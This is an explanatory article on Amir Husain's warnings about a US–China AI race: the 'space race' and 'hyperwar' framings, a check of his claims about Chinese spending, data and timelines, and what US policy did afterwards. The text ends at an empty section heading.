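# Amir Husain on the US–China AI race and US national security strategy

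## Who is Amir Husain, and what did he mean by a new space race?

Amir Husain is a Pakistani-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has warned since 2017 that the United States could lose its lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to China and other rivals. He first made the case at length in *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence*, written with John R. Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and published in *Foreign Policy* on 3 November 2017. Allen and Husain compared AI to the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and called for a similar national effort with public money, political leadership and a new generation of scientists. This space-race framing is broader than the arms-race framing, which holds that states are competing to build AI weapons out of fear of one another.

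Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI software company in Austin, Texas, in 2013 and ran it until 2024. Its customers included Boeing and the US military, so he had a commercial interest in the technology as well as first-hand knowledge of it. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, gave SparkCognition an award in August 2017, three months before the article came out. In 2018 Husain served on the AI task force of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He draws on his company's work when he writes about war. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) reports that SparkCognition built software that was better than people at judging when to abort a take-off, and that the company then moved on to air combat.

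Allen commanded US and international forces in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013. He was on SparkCognition's board when the article appeared, as the authors' note discloses in Gulf News' reprint, *The next space race is artificial intelligence*. Some of the two men's proposals, such as tax breaks for AI companies, would have helped SparkCognition and similar firms. They could still be right, but the potential benefit to SparkCognition is a reason to check who else was making the same argument and on what evidence.

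### The autumn of 2017

In July 2017 China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's central aim is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to a 2018 article in Foreign Policy, China wants its AI sector to be worth $150 billion by then. The plan goes together with military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. A commentary on the Council on Foreign Relations website describes joint laboratories and test sites where a self-driving luxury car and a self-driving tank might take turns on the same track.

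*China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) presents the Chinese document as an imitation of three reports that the Obama administration issued in late 2016. Another influence was a Go match in March 2016, in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. According to the Asia Society, more than 280 million people in China watched, and the excitement there was slightly less intense than the American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Sputnik had led the US government to create NASA and spend heavily on mathematics and science teaching.

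On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin gave an "open lesson" for the first day of the Russian school year. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. Putin told them that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Most people who repeated the remark left out the rest of what he said. Fortune (2017) reported that he also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead. The promise is open to doubt, but it makes the speech a weaker declaration of a race than the famous line suggests. Within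 days, IFLScience had nonetheless used the words "next space race" in a headline about the speech.

Two days before Allen and Husain's article came out, Eric Schmidt spoke at a CNAS conference in Washington. Schmidt was then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and led an advisory board to the Pentagon. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said China planned to catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He then recalled how the "Sputnik moment" had produced NASA and said of the present, "This is that moment." He added that he did not care whether fear or a wish to lead moved the country to act. He wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians, whom he would gladly have hired at Google.

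The Verge reported the talk under the headline *Eric Schmidt says US could fail in the AI competition with China* (2017). Schmidt's forecast was milder. He expected the American lead to last about five years, after which the two countries might be level.

Robert Work, until recently deputy secretary of defense, was at the same conference. In *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), he told Breaking Defense that Schmidt was "absolutely right" about the lack of a national strategy. He said the response had to come from the top of the government because the Pentagon could not provide it alone. He suggested free university education for promising AI students in return for service in a reserve corps. Asked whether the country would do anything so large without a shock like Sputnik, Work replied, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind."

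So Allen and Husain were joining others who already held this view, and the people in this group knew one another. Work co-chaired the CNAS task force on which Husain sat in 2018, and he contributed to a book that Husain and Allen published that year through SparkCognition's own press. By July 2020 Allen was president of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and he moderated its *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020), a conversation with Schmidt and Work, who by then led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Their agreement shows that the idea had serious backing in defence circles, but it is weaker evidence that the idea was right because they knew one another.

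### The article step by step

Allen and Husain begin with Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader warned his party caucus on 7 January 1958 that the winner of the space race would gain "control, total control, over the Earth", for tyranny or for freedom. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a book on President Eisenhower, Johnson ranked the race for outer space above the race to build ballistic missiles. His motives were mixed. According to The Space Review, Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both expected interest in Sputnik to fade, and Johnson took up the cause after an aide, George Reedy, urged him "to plunge heavily into this one", partly because it was good politics for the Democrats. The original space race was therefore partly something that politicians chose to declare. Allen and Husain concede that one can accuse Johnson of hyperbole,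 and Putin of hyperbole "and, perhaps, worse", but they find the same truth in both men's words, that leadership in a decisive technology brings power over other countries.

Next they give their credentials (one had commanded 150,000 troops, the other invents AI systems) and say what the power consists of. Their military examples are software that flies combat aircraft and algorithms that show commanders the battlefield in unprecedented detail. In most of the economy, they expect AI to become "the most potent enabler of competitive advantage", with effects well beyond the loss of factory jobs. The rivals they name are China, which has its 2017 plan, and Russia, which is developing the MiG-41, a fighter that AI might control at six times the speed of sound.

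They wrote that the United States had three weaknesses compared with these rivals: the absence of AI from the high-level national agenda, cuts to science and technology funding, and curbs on immigration. All three were criticisms of the Trump administration, then in its first year, and Schmidt had made much the same criticisms on Wednesday of that week. The middle of the article covers four problems: research that foreign competitors can copy before patents protect it, export rules that leave markets to those competitors, Chinese gains in supercomputers and in papers on deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI), and China's success in attracting talent and buying American technology companies.

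After criticizing Elon Musk and other "AI alarmists", Allen and Husain return to the space race. They write that Johnson was sitting directly behind President Kennedy when he asked Congress to fund a moon landing, and that the audience that mattered included millions of young Americans who would later name the speech as their reason for studying mathematics, computing or engineering. Putin had also been talking to schoolchildren, and Allen and Husain ask how many of them now dream of studying computer science and building the next great machines for Russia. They offer no figures for the effect of either speech. But they preferred the space race to the nuclear arms race as a model because they wanted a competition that would draw people into science, and they write that the race for AI need not be "a story about fear of technology".

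Allen and Husain argued that the United States was ahead in 2017 but could squander its lead. Their article's web address contains the words "America is losing to China", but editors commonly choose headlines and web addresses, so the text is a better guide to their view. There they write that the United States is "at risk of losing" and that its competitors are "on our heels", meaning close behind. They also write that the competition is "outpacing us", but only in particular fields.

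### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who calls AI the next space race is making three claims, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

First, the stakes are high. Husain had said so on his own three months earlier, when he told C4ISRNET (2017), a defence news site, that "dominance in AI will translate into economic advantage and dominance in the battlefield". The comparison with the space race arguably understates the stakes. Landing on the moon brought prestige and much useful engineering, but did not itself win any markets. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across the whole economy, and Husain expects the country that leads in it to gain in nearly everything else.

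The comparison also implies that someone can lose. Unlike Kennedy's race, the AI race Allen and Husain describe has no stated finishing line. The closest their article comes to defining defeat is the danger of America "ceding its leadership in critical areas of defence and industry". Leadership is relative and can shift from year to year or differ between, say, research papers and fighter aircraft, so who is winning depends heavily on what one counts. By this standard, even parity, which Schmidt thought possible within five years, would be a kind of loss.

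Last, the comparison calls for national mobilisation with the "fierce focus" of the Cold War, directed and partly paid for by the government. This does not follow from the other two claims, because a country's companies might already be running the race well. Schmidt himself remarked at CNAS that private money was paying for the boom in AI, and the 2018 article in Foreign Policy pointed out that the Cold War pattern of government investment leading and business following had reversed. Allen took account of this when he made the argument again without Husain. In Brookings Institution's *Trump's 1st State of the Union*, a commentary from early 2018, he wrote that the government had not put a man on the moon by itself, and he asked for a shared project of the public and private sectors. He also wanted government oversight and safeguards against unintended harm, which had little place in the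 joint article. His language about the stakes had grown stronger too, and he thought AI would matter more than the Manhattan Project, the Marshall Plan or the space programme.

The press soon mixed the space-race and arms-race framings. By the end of November 2017, Cohen had combined the two in CNN's *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (2017), which reported Work's view that the country faced another "Sputnik moment". Allen and Husain were partly responsible for the overlap, since their own urgency came largely from a theory about war.

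### Hyperwar

Allen and Husain had published that theory in July 2017 as "On Hyperwar", in Proceedings, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, the cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to analyse combat. People still set the broad aims, but machines plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of decisions without further instruction, and each cycle takes almost no time. The word predates their article. Allen and Husain mention its use in the Second World War, and *Battlefield of the Future*, an earlier collection of essays on 21st-century warfare, has a chapter on "Parallel War and Hyperwar" by Richard Szafranski, an Air Force colonel. The central features of Allen and Husain's version are speed and simultaneous action by many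 machines.

Two short pieces of fiction in the article show why delay alarmed them. In one, dated 2 January 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples an American destroyer within minutes, after an unnoticed cyberattack, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In the other, dated May 2027, a destroyer with AI defences detects the intrusion in microseconds, launches its own swarm and stays afloat, though with dead and wounded. The sailors are equally brave in both, but the second ship survives because of investment that had to be made years before the attack.

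On this theory, a late starter cannot simply make up the difference with more ships or troops, for two reasons. First, a side that waits for human decisions may lose the engagement before it has made any. Second, a human pilot takes years to train, but once one program has learned to fly a mission, an air force can copy it into every aircraft it owns. Husain said in his C4ISRNET interview that the United States had long been able to afford better training than anyone else, and that autonomous "pilots" would shrink that advantage, even against an enemy with older aircraft.

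In the same interview, Husain warned that too little human control, too soon, would put transparency and safety at risk. He expected that a person would still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, at least in peacetime and in low-intensity conflicts. Invented sea battles don't prove anything about real ones. The case for hurrying depends on the premise that rivals are already building such forces. "On Hyperwar" supports that premise with little more than a statement that "near-peer opponents" are investing heavily and have some AI-powered weapons, such as cruise missiles, in service. It does not name those opponents. Allen and Husain did so in their Foreign Policy article four months later, where most of their evidence was about China.

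## What did Husain warn about China, and how have the warnings held up?

Husain gave his fullest account of China's strengths on 15 March 2018, at the press briefing where CNAS launched its AI task force. He spoke alongside Work and Paul Scharre, the task force's executive director. He was answering reporters off the cuff, and in the transcript (CNAS, 2018) he gives two different versions of some figures. His claims were still specific enough to check, and most concern China's money, its data and the time it would need to catch up.

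### The $150 billion

Husain told reporters that the US government was spending $1.2–1.3 billion a year on AI "when China is spending $150 billion a year". On those figures, China was outspending the United States by more than a hundred to one. He thought public money mattered because companies later build products on the technology it pays for. His examples were satellite navigation, mobile networks and the microprocessor, all of which he traced to military funding.

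Earlier in the briefing, Husain had spoken of China spending $150 billion "in 2030", which suggests that the figure came from China's 2017 AI plan. In that plan, the State Council set targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). One trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion, the figure that CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) had given for the target a month before the briefing. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) treats the target as annual revenue, while Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* treats the plan's targets as gross output. Either way, the figure describes what companies would produce or sell in 2030, and Husain, or whoever gave him the number, had turned it into a government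 budget for 2018.

By its own count, China has already passed the target. On 2 December 2026, an industry ministry official put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) and more than 6,600 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The total depends on what officials count as "core", so it is a weak measure of technical strength.

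The Chinese government's actual spending on AI in 2018 is harder to establish. Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated it in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They started with the finance ministry's total for all public spending on science and technology that year, which was $120.7 billion and so rules out $150 billion for AI alone.

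They then estimated AI's share from two funding programmes that publish descriptions of their projects:

- For basic research, they searched the National Natural Science Foundation's grants for AI keywords and found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own categories gave 1.2–3.2%.
- For applied research and development, they read funding calls covering 594 sub-projects. A strict test counted 22 of these as AI and a generous one 85, and they settled on a share of 3–10% of the money.
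- For defence, they had almost nothing to go on. They supposed that the spending the ministry left unexplained might be military, that about 60% of it was research and development, and that 1–10% of that was AI.

Together these gave a range of $2.0–8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence that the true figure was a few billion dollars, but moderate to high confidence that it was not tens of billions. That difference is justified, because a wrong guess about AI's share could easily halve or double the result, but only far more extreme assumptions would bring it to tens of billions. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's government was probably not dramatically outspending America's.

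*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is a study for the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded US centre. It estimates that three Chinese funding programmes spent at least $138 million on non-defence AI research in 2018. Acharya and Arnold's approach gives $211–452 million for the same programmes. Most of the difference comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues counted a project only if AI was its main subject, as the US government does in its budget figures. They declined to estimate a national total because the two programmes with adequate data cover only about a tenth of China's public non-defence research.

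Some analysts disagreed. CNAS (2019) put Chinese government spending on AI "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars" and noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan. Colvin and colleagues examined one such pledge, a $15 billion fund in Tianjin, and found that it did not appear to be an annual sum, to be limited to research, or to represent actual spending. Much of this money is in guidance funds, state-backed venture capital funds that often raise far less than they announce. On generous assumptions, Acharya and Arnold estimated that these funds might have invested $2–8 billion in AI businesses in 2018.

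Husain's mistake was common. MIT Technology Review describes a similar figure, $70 billion by 2020, that circulated in Washington after an Air Force general used it in a speech. The general had not said that the money was public or for research.

Chinese public spending has grown considerably since then. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) reports that the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in January 2025. Bank of America expected the public sector to provide up to $56 billion of China's AI capital spending that year, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). That money would pay for equipment and buildings more than for research, and it is little more than a third of Husain's figure. But Recorded Future judged in 2025 that government-led funding in China likely exceeded that of American federal and state governments, so the direction of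 his warning now looks right.

He paid less attention to private investment, where the US leads. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). This understates China's total, according to the report, because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. China's planned data centre network would cost roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026).

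### Cameras, scores and training data

Husain's second warning was about data. If a country deploys 5 million cameras, he said, and runs computer vision on everything they record, it collects objects and situations that nobody else has, and can train better systems on them. He credited the recent success of deep learning to better algorithms and computers "but mainly more data". Looser rules would add to the advantage, because each system a country puts on the street gathers data for the next one. He made the same argument about the drones China was selling abroad. (Later in the briefing the 5 million cameras became 5,000, so neither number should carry much weight.)

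In 2018 this was a reasonable view. Image recognition was one of deep learning's main successes, and the State Council had listed "massive data resources" among China's advantages. A company with access to police video could plausibly build better face recognition.

But the language models that came to lead the field learn mostly from text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who worry about a shortage of training data mean high-quality human text and web data. Street cameras produce neither. Carefully selecting data can also make up for having less of it. The same report says OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers pruned and cleaned their data. The camera argument has therefore failed to explain who would lead in general-purpose AI, though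 footage may still help with robots, cars and surveillance itself.

Husain also ranked computing power below data, but a lack of computing power has turned out to constrain China at least as much. In December 2026, China's industry ministry still listed high-end chips among the breakthroughs it needed, Xinhua reported. His point about a state's power to organise data has held up better. According to the same report, 106 industry consortia are building high-quality datasets under government guidance, and these datasets are probably more useful to developers than raw video.

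Husain was only partly right about regulation. He said China did not seem to worry about it, but Recorded Future judged that Chinese regulation likely slows developers who make products for the public and is unlikely to hold back work at the frontier.

At the briefing, Husain also said that every Chinese citizen now had a "reliability score", which an algorithm supposedly calculated from what people bought, watched and read, and where they went. He and Allen gave a similar account in the U.S. Naval Institute's Proceedings in August 2018, describing a new system to evaluate citizens' loyalty to the state. The system would reportedly draw on online activity, shopping and attendance at protests, and deny loans or flights to people with low scores.

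China had no such national score. Its social credit system grew out of a 2014 planning document and consists of separate court blacklists, records of whether companies obey regulations, and local points schemes in some cities. People on the courts' list of defaulters can lose the right to buy plane tickets. Wang describes investors using a national debtor blacklist against company founders who cannot buy back the investors' shares. Blacklisting can ruin a founder, but it results from an unpaid debt, not from an algorithm's rating of their character.

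Allen and Husain also wrote, more broadly, that a state that can tap a few thousand telephone lines leaves some room for dissent, while a state that can monitor everyone all the time leaves much less. That is a good reason to fear AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, but it is not evidence that such a government will build better AI.

### Five years

At the same briefing, Aaron Mehta of Defense News asked how far ahead of China the United States was. Husain replied that Schmidt's view was five years, and that he did not "necessarily disagree with that if current trends continue". He might have meant that America was five years ahead, or that China would catch up in five years. Schmidt's 2017 forecast supports the second reading because it was about how long the lead would last. Husain's condition does too, since future trends can't change the size of the existing lead. The trends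 he had in mind were visa difficulties for students and their spouses, and the gap in government funding.

Work confused matters by using the same number in the other sense. He had heard Schmidt say that he went to an AlphaGo match thinking the United States was five years ahead, and came back thinking it would be lucky to be one year ahead. When asked for his own estimate, Work said that he would never approach any competition by saying "we're ahead", and that Americans should behave as though the two countries were level. This is a sensible attitude for a defence official, but it also means that some of the warnings from this circle were meant to motivate people and are poor evidence of how large the gap was.

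If Husain was forecasting parity, he expected it in March 2023, and China had not caught up by then. Chinese companies were rushing to build rivals to ChatGPT, and by the middle of that year they had produced at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, according to Wang. The forecast looked much better two years later. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that American and Chinese models traded places at the top of the rankings in 2025, and that by March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7%.

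The most useful comparison for late 2026 is between the best closed models, which are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

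Other estimates show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, finds a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. An analyst in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6–18 months. None of these estimates covers unreleased models, so the true American lead could be longer. The public evidence still suggests a lead of months rather than years.

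China is already ahead in some respects. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Wang reports that the next month, Chinese open-weight models made up about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main library of such models. The United States still releases more notable models. Stanford HAI counted 50 American and 30 Chinese ones in 2025.

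Husain was right that the US lead would shrink, but he expected this a few years before it happened. His reasons hold up less well, since China closed most of the gap without a budget of $150 billion a year and while American companies were investing far more than Chinese ones. He also overstated China's declared aim. He told reporters that China had said it would "achieve domination by 2030", but the goal in its 2017 plan was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

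### Papers, supercomputers and weapons

The Foreign Policy article with Allen also claimed that China was publishing more papers than the United States on deep learning. Four months earlier, the State Council's plan had ranked China second in the world for scientific papers on AI. Both statements could be true, since deep learning is only one branch of AI.

China now clearly leads the United States in AI papers. In 2024 it produced 17.8% of AI publications and drew 20.6% of citations, against 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. These shares are rough because 39% of the publications had no identifiable country. China has also narrowed the gap in the most-cited papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 64 had American authors and 33 had Chinese ones. For 2024 the numbers were 46 and 41.

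The other claim, quoted here from Gulf News' reprint, is that China was "beating America in fielding supercomputers". That was fair in November 2017, when China's Sunway TaihuLight led the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the American machine Summit overtook it the following June. Traditional supercomputers then became a poor measure of strength in AI, because companies train their models in commercial data centres full of specialised chips. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

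The military examples are the weakest part of the case. Allen and Husain's Russian example, the MiG-41 fighter, existed only on paper in 2017, so it is evidence of what Russia wanted but not of what its engineers could build. At the briefing, Husain added a Chinese modular cruise missile that "will contain" AI, but he didn't say what the AI would do.

In an August 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article, Allen and Husain wrote that China's air force had for years been turning J-6 and J-7 fighters, designs from the 1950s and 1960s, into autonomous drones. They reasoned that software and sensors can make obsolete equipment useful again at low cost, much as American guidance kits had turned unguided bombs into precise ones. That is plausible, and a large fleet of expendable jets could wear down an enemy's air defences whether or not it used AI. But "autonomous" can describe anything from an autopilot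 on a fixed route to a machine that picks its own targets, and Allen and Husain did not specify which they meant. They admitted that it was unclear how China meant to use the aircraft.

Scharre was more cautious at the briefing, saying that the Chinese military, like others, was still working out what to do with AI and that some of its experiments copied American ones. Spending estimates do little to settle the matter. Acharya and Arnold estimated that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018, but with very low certainty.

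A civilian product has since provided better evidence of a military use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Anyone can download the model, including China's armed forces and their opponents.

| Husain's claim | Evidence since | Verdict |
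|---|---|---|
| China spends $150 billion a year on AI, against $1.2–1.3 billion in the US | Acharya and Arnold: $2.0–8.4 billion of public research money in 2018 | Wrong; he probably took an industry target for a budget |
| Mass surveillance gives China better training data | Leading language models learn mostly from text | Plausible for image recognition, wrong for language models |
| Every citizen has a "reliability score" | Separate blacklists, company records and local schemes | Wrong, though some of the penalties are real |
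| Five years, "if current trends continue" | Rough parity in 2025–26; a gap of about 3–10 months on most measures in 2026 | Right about direction, early about timing |
| China publishes more papers on deep learning (with Allen) | Stanford HAI: China leads in AI papers and citations | Right, and more so now |
| China is ahead in supercomputers (with Allen) | The US retook first place in June 2018 | Right at the time, soon out of date |
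| Russia is developing an AI-flown MiG-41 (with Allen) | A paper project in 2017 | Unproven |
| China is turning old jets into autonomous drones (with Allen) | No detail on how autonomous they are or what they are for | Plausible, but weak evidence about AI |

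## What did Husain want the US government to do, and what has it done since?

Husain made his proposals in the 2017 Foreign Policy article with Allen and at the CNAS briefing in March 2018, where he repeated some from the article and added others of his own.

| Proposal | His reason | Where he made it |
|---|---|---|
| More public money for AI research, and more grants to public universities | China was investing billions while the White House proposed cuts | With Allen, and alone |
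| More green cards (permanent residence) for AI experts | China was attracting better talent | With Allen |
| Faster patents, and government help in intellectual property disputes | Rivals could copy published research before a patent protected it | With Allen |
| Tax breaks, a limited tax holiday and other support for small AI firms | Washington had helped clean energy and electric cars in similar ways | With Allen |
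| Fewer curbs on sales to allies | Customers whom America refused would buy from China or build their own | With Allen, and alone |
| A national AI centre with real funding | Military money had paid for technologies that later made fortunes | Alone |
| Publicly funded datasets that respect American values | The United States could not film its citizens as China did | Alone |
| Military buying fast enough for software | AI changes in months, and procurement takes years | Alone |

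SparkCognition stood to gain from several of these, including the faster military contracts. Husain also founded SparkCognition Government Systems, which Robert Work chaired, according to UT Austin's *Amir Husain*.

There is no good evidence that Husain caused any of the policies described below. Others also advocated most of his ideas, some of them before he did. For instance, Work told the briefing that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board had recommended an AI centre of excellence before Work left office in July 2017.

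### The price of a space programme

A reporter at the briefing asked whether the country could still manage anything like its response to Sputnik. Husain answered that the space programme received 3 to 4.5% of federal spending for about a decade, peaking in 1966, and that it took "guts" to defend spending that much on something that might fail.

Husain was right about NASA's peak share of federal spending but remembered the country's commitment to the space race as lasting longer than it did. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* put the share at 4.4% in 1966, but it was above 3% only from 1964 to 1967 and averaged about 2.8% over 1962–71. By 1969, when astronauts first landed on the moon, it had fallen to 2.3%.

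The federal government spent $4.108 trillion in fiscal year 2018, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Final Monthly Treasury Statement* (2018). Husain's range of 3–4.5% would have been $123–185 billion, and the true ten-year average about $115 billion. He put federal AI spending at $1.2 billion, or 0.03% of the budget, so matching his range would have required 100 to 150 times as much.

Husain never quite asked for this. Earlier in the briefing he had wondered whether America should spend $175 billion, which is within the range, but then said only that he hoped for more than $1.2 billion. The $1.2 billion baseline was incomplete, because it matches the Obama administration's estimate for unclassified research in 2016 and so leaves out secret military work.

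The comparison fails because AI has private funding. The government was the only customer for moon missions in the 1960s because nobody could make money from them, whereas AI companies have plenty of customers and investors. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that five technology companies were set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That is several times the top of Husain's range, even after adjusting for inflation. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts $720–740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone. These four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

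But public and private money buy different things. The companies are mostly paying for chips and data centres that they expect to earn a return, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. They have less reason to fund research that nobody can sell yet, or to train students who may work for a competitor. This supports Husain's call for more public money, but much less than a second Apollo programme would cost.

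### Research money since 2017

In September 2019 a task force of 20 people, including Husain and Eric Schmidt, made a more detailed request in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Innovation and National Security*. The task force found that the United States led in AI but that others were closing the gap, and that private investment could not replace federal research money. It argued that the United States should respond to China mainly by doing better at home: "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it."

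The report presents the views of a group, whose members endorsed its "general policy thrust" but not necessarily every finding or recommendation. Husain sent comments and edits on the draft and, unlike some other members, did not add a dissent. The report is therefore fair evidence of his general outlook, though not of his position on any one proposal.

In *Restore Federal Funding for Research and Development*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the task force recommended raising federal research and development funding from 0.7% to 1.1% of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year. It also recommended up to $20 billion a year for universities over five years. The first increase, about $84 billion a year across all fields of science, is well below what an Apollo-sized share of the budget would have given to AI alone.

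The US government has been more willing to call for a national effort on AI than to fund one. In February 2019 President Trump signed the American AI Initiative, an executive order that told agencies to prioritize AI in their research, open up data and train workers. The order provided no new money, and the task force judged the administration's efforts on AI "too incremental and narrow in scale". In 2021 Schmidt and Work's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed that the government double its civilian AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. By the middle of the decade civilian agencies were still spending only a few billion dollars a year.

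The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 came closer to what Husain wanted. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, most of it to help companies build factories in the United States. It also authorised large increases for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computer science at American universities. But Congress still had to approve the foundation's money each year, and for 2024 it provided about $9 billion of the roughly $15.6 billion authorised.

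The White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half for 2026. It also proposed a NASA budget that would have been the smallest since 1961 after inflation, according to The Planetary Society's *FY2026 NASA Historical Budget with Proposed Cut Context*. Congress rejected most of both cuts. Husain had complained in 2017 that the White House wanted to cut the agencies that had long backed AI, and his complaint still applied eight years later.

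AI firms did get a tax break in July 2025, when Congress restored companies' ability, lost in 2022, to deduct domestic research costs in the year they incur them. Small firms could apply the change to earlier years. This helps start-ups with large payrolls of engineers, but it is open to every industry, and Allen and Husain had wanted a tax holiday specifically for AI start-ups.

### Copied research and open universities

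Allen and Husain complained that American researchers publish their discoveries before anyone has protected them, and that top universities put their lectures online, so competitors can easily copy the work. Four months later, in his opening remarks at the briefing, Husain praised the same universities as "paragons of openness". Aaron Mehta of Defense News later cited an admiral's warning to Congress that students from China were learning American methods and taking them home, and asked Husain whether the universities should restrict what such students can learn.

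Husain supported admitting foreign students. He said that he had come to the country as one himself, and that his company had contributed more than $100 million to Austin's economy over three years. He argued that universities need not teach undergraduates classified material, and that even students who go home spread American influence. He worried more about those who never come. He said a student who hears that his wife might not be able to join him for years, and who sees neo-Nazis on the TV news, can choose Australia or China instead.

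These views are easier to reconcile than they appear. As Husain pointed out, new AI papers appear online faster than anyone can read them. Keeping a Chinese student out of Texas would not stop researchers in Beijing from reading those papers, and America would lose the student. But China's access to published research also weakens the case for faster patents, because an inventor has to disclose an invention to patent it, and an American patent has no force inside China. Faster patents might help a company sue over products sold in the United States, but they would do little to stop the copying that Allen and Husain described.

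The government has since been tougher about protecting intellectual property, though more through trade policy than through patent law. In 2018 Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly in response to the theft of American technology. The task force praised the White House for confronting China over theft, but thought it was "over-weaponizing trade policy" in a way that would harm American innovation in the long term.

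Husain also saw openness as a way to compete with a richer rival. "Maybe we cannot outspend the Chinese," he told reporters, so America should think "asymmetrically", relying on strengths that the other side cannot easily match. He had in mind America's ability to draw people and ideas from all over the world. He did not turn this into a plan, and deferred to Work as the expert on asymmetry. He was also working from a mistaken figure for China's budget, but his advice does not depend on it, because talent would be worth attracting even if America were outspending China.

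Projected numbers of doctorates support Husain on this point. Chinese universities were on course to produce more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States, according to a projection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. More than 16,000 of the American doctorates would go to international students. Excluding those, China would produce more than three times as many STEM doctorates as the United States.

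The task force proposed to "staple a green card to an advanced diploma" for foreigners who earn a STEM master's degree or doctorate in the United States. It also backed a visa for up to 75,000 immigrant entrepreneurs a year. On spying, it preferred case-by-case checks by the FBI to broad bans on Chinese students.

Policy has moved further from this proposal than from any of Husain's others. Congress came close to adopting part of it in 2022, when the House passed an exemption from the green card limits for people with STEM doctorates, but negotiators dropped it from the final CHIPS and Science Act. In October 2023 President Biden told agencies to make visas easier for AI experts to get, and Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers training American workers at length but barely mentions recruiting foreign researchers. Two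 months later he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. A large company can pay that for a star researcher, but a start-up like the one Husain founded would find it much harder.

### Drones, then chips

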